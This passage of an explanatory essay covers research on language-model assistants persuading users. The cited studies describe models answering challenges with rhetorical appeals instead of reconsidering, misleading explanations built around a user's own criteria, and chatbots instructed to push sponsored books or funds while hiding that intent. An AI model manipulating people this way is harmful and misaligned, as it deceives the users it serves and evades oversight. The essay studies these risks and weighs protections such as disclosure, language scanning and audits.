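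Questioning an assistant's advice may not expose its mistakes. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who challenged analyses that a language model had written. The model responded with more appeals to logic, credibility and emotion instead of reconsidering, even when it was wrong.

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that an explanation built around a user's own criteria can steer her decision, especially if it is plausible but inaccurate. For example, an assistant might recommend a gallery to a traveller because it once saw her pick a sculpture park. If she cares about quiet places, telling her that the gallery is peaceful may convince her better than giving the real reason.

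Having to persuade users gives an assistant a reason to be plausible, but this makes it understandable only if users can check what it says and the truth is also the most convincing thing it could say. Both conditions will often hold for an assistant with the right goal, but usually not for one with the wrong goal.

### What might protect users

People in the trials barely discounted advice when they were told about the adviser's interests, although the theory of strategic advice assumes that people who know about a bias will do so. The warning and labels in the book trial lowered the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fund experiment, the chatbot was just as influential when investors knew that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice.

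Part of the problem may be that people overlook labels. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier test of advertising in chatbots, 29 participants neither noticed nor clicked on the disclosure, while 27 noticed it and only 4 clicked on it. But the readers in the book trial had also read a warning beforehand. An investor who knows that an adviser has a conflict of interest still doesn't know from that which fund is cheaper, so she may have no better guide than its advice.

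A developer could instead scan conversations for manipulative language. In Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues' policy trials, 30.3% of messages from the chatbot with manipulative instructions contained an appeal to fear, guilt or something similar, compared with 8.8% from the chatbot with instructions not to deceive. Yet the two were about equally good at changing opinions on policy. Filtering out such language would make conversations more honest, which is valuable in itself, but on this evidence it wouldn't stop a chatbot from steering people's opinions.

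Making steering easier to notice may work better, because an adviser then has to steer less to avoid detection. In the book trial, the chatbot told to hide its intent lost about half of its advantage over the search engine. Regular audits might make companies hold back in the same way. But that chatbot still got 40.7% of readers to choose a sponsored book, and hardly any of them could identify what it had promoted.

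The law also limits manipulation, but it may not cover small harms. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Getting a reader to pick a different novel wouldn't count, even if a company did it to millions of people.

In the book trial, removing all persuasion reduced the choice of sponsored books the most. When the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of readers chose one, not significantly more than with the search engine. An adviser could likewise show a few options with plain descriptions, without arguing for any of them. It would still control what the user sees, and it would be much less useful than a good adviser that makes recommendations. The investors who chose the better fund because a chatbot recommended it might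 have chosen the worse one if the chatbot had only listed the fees.
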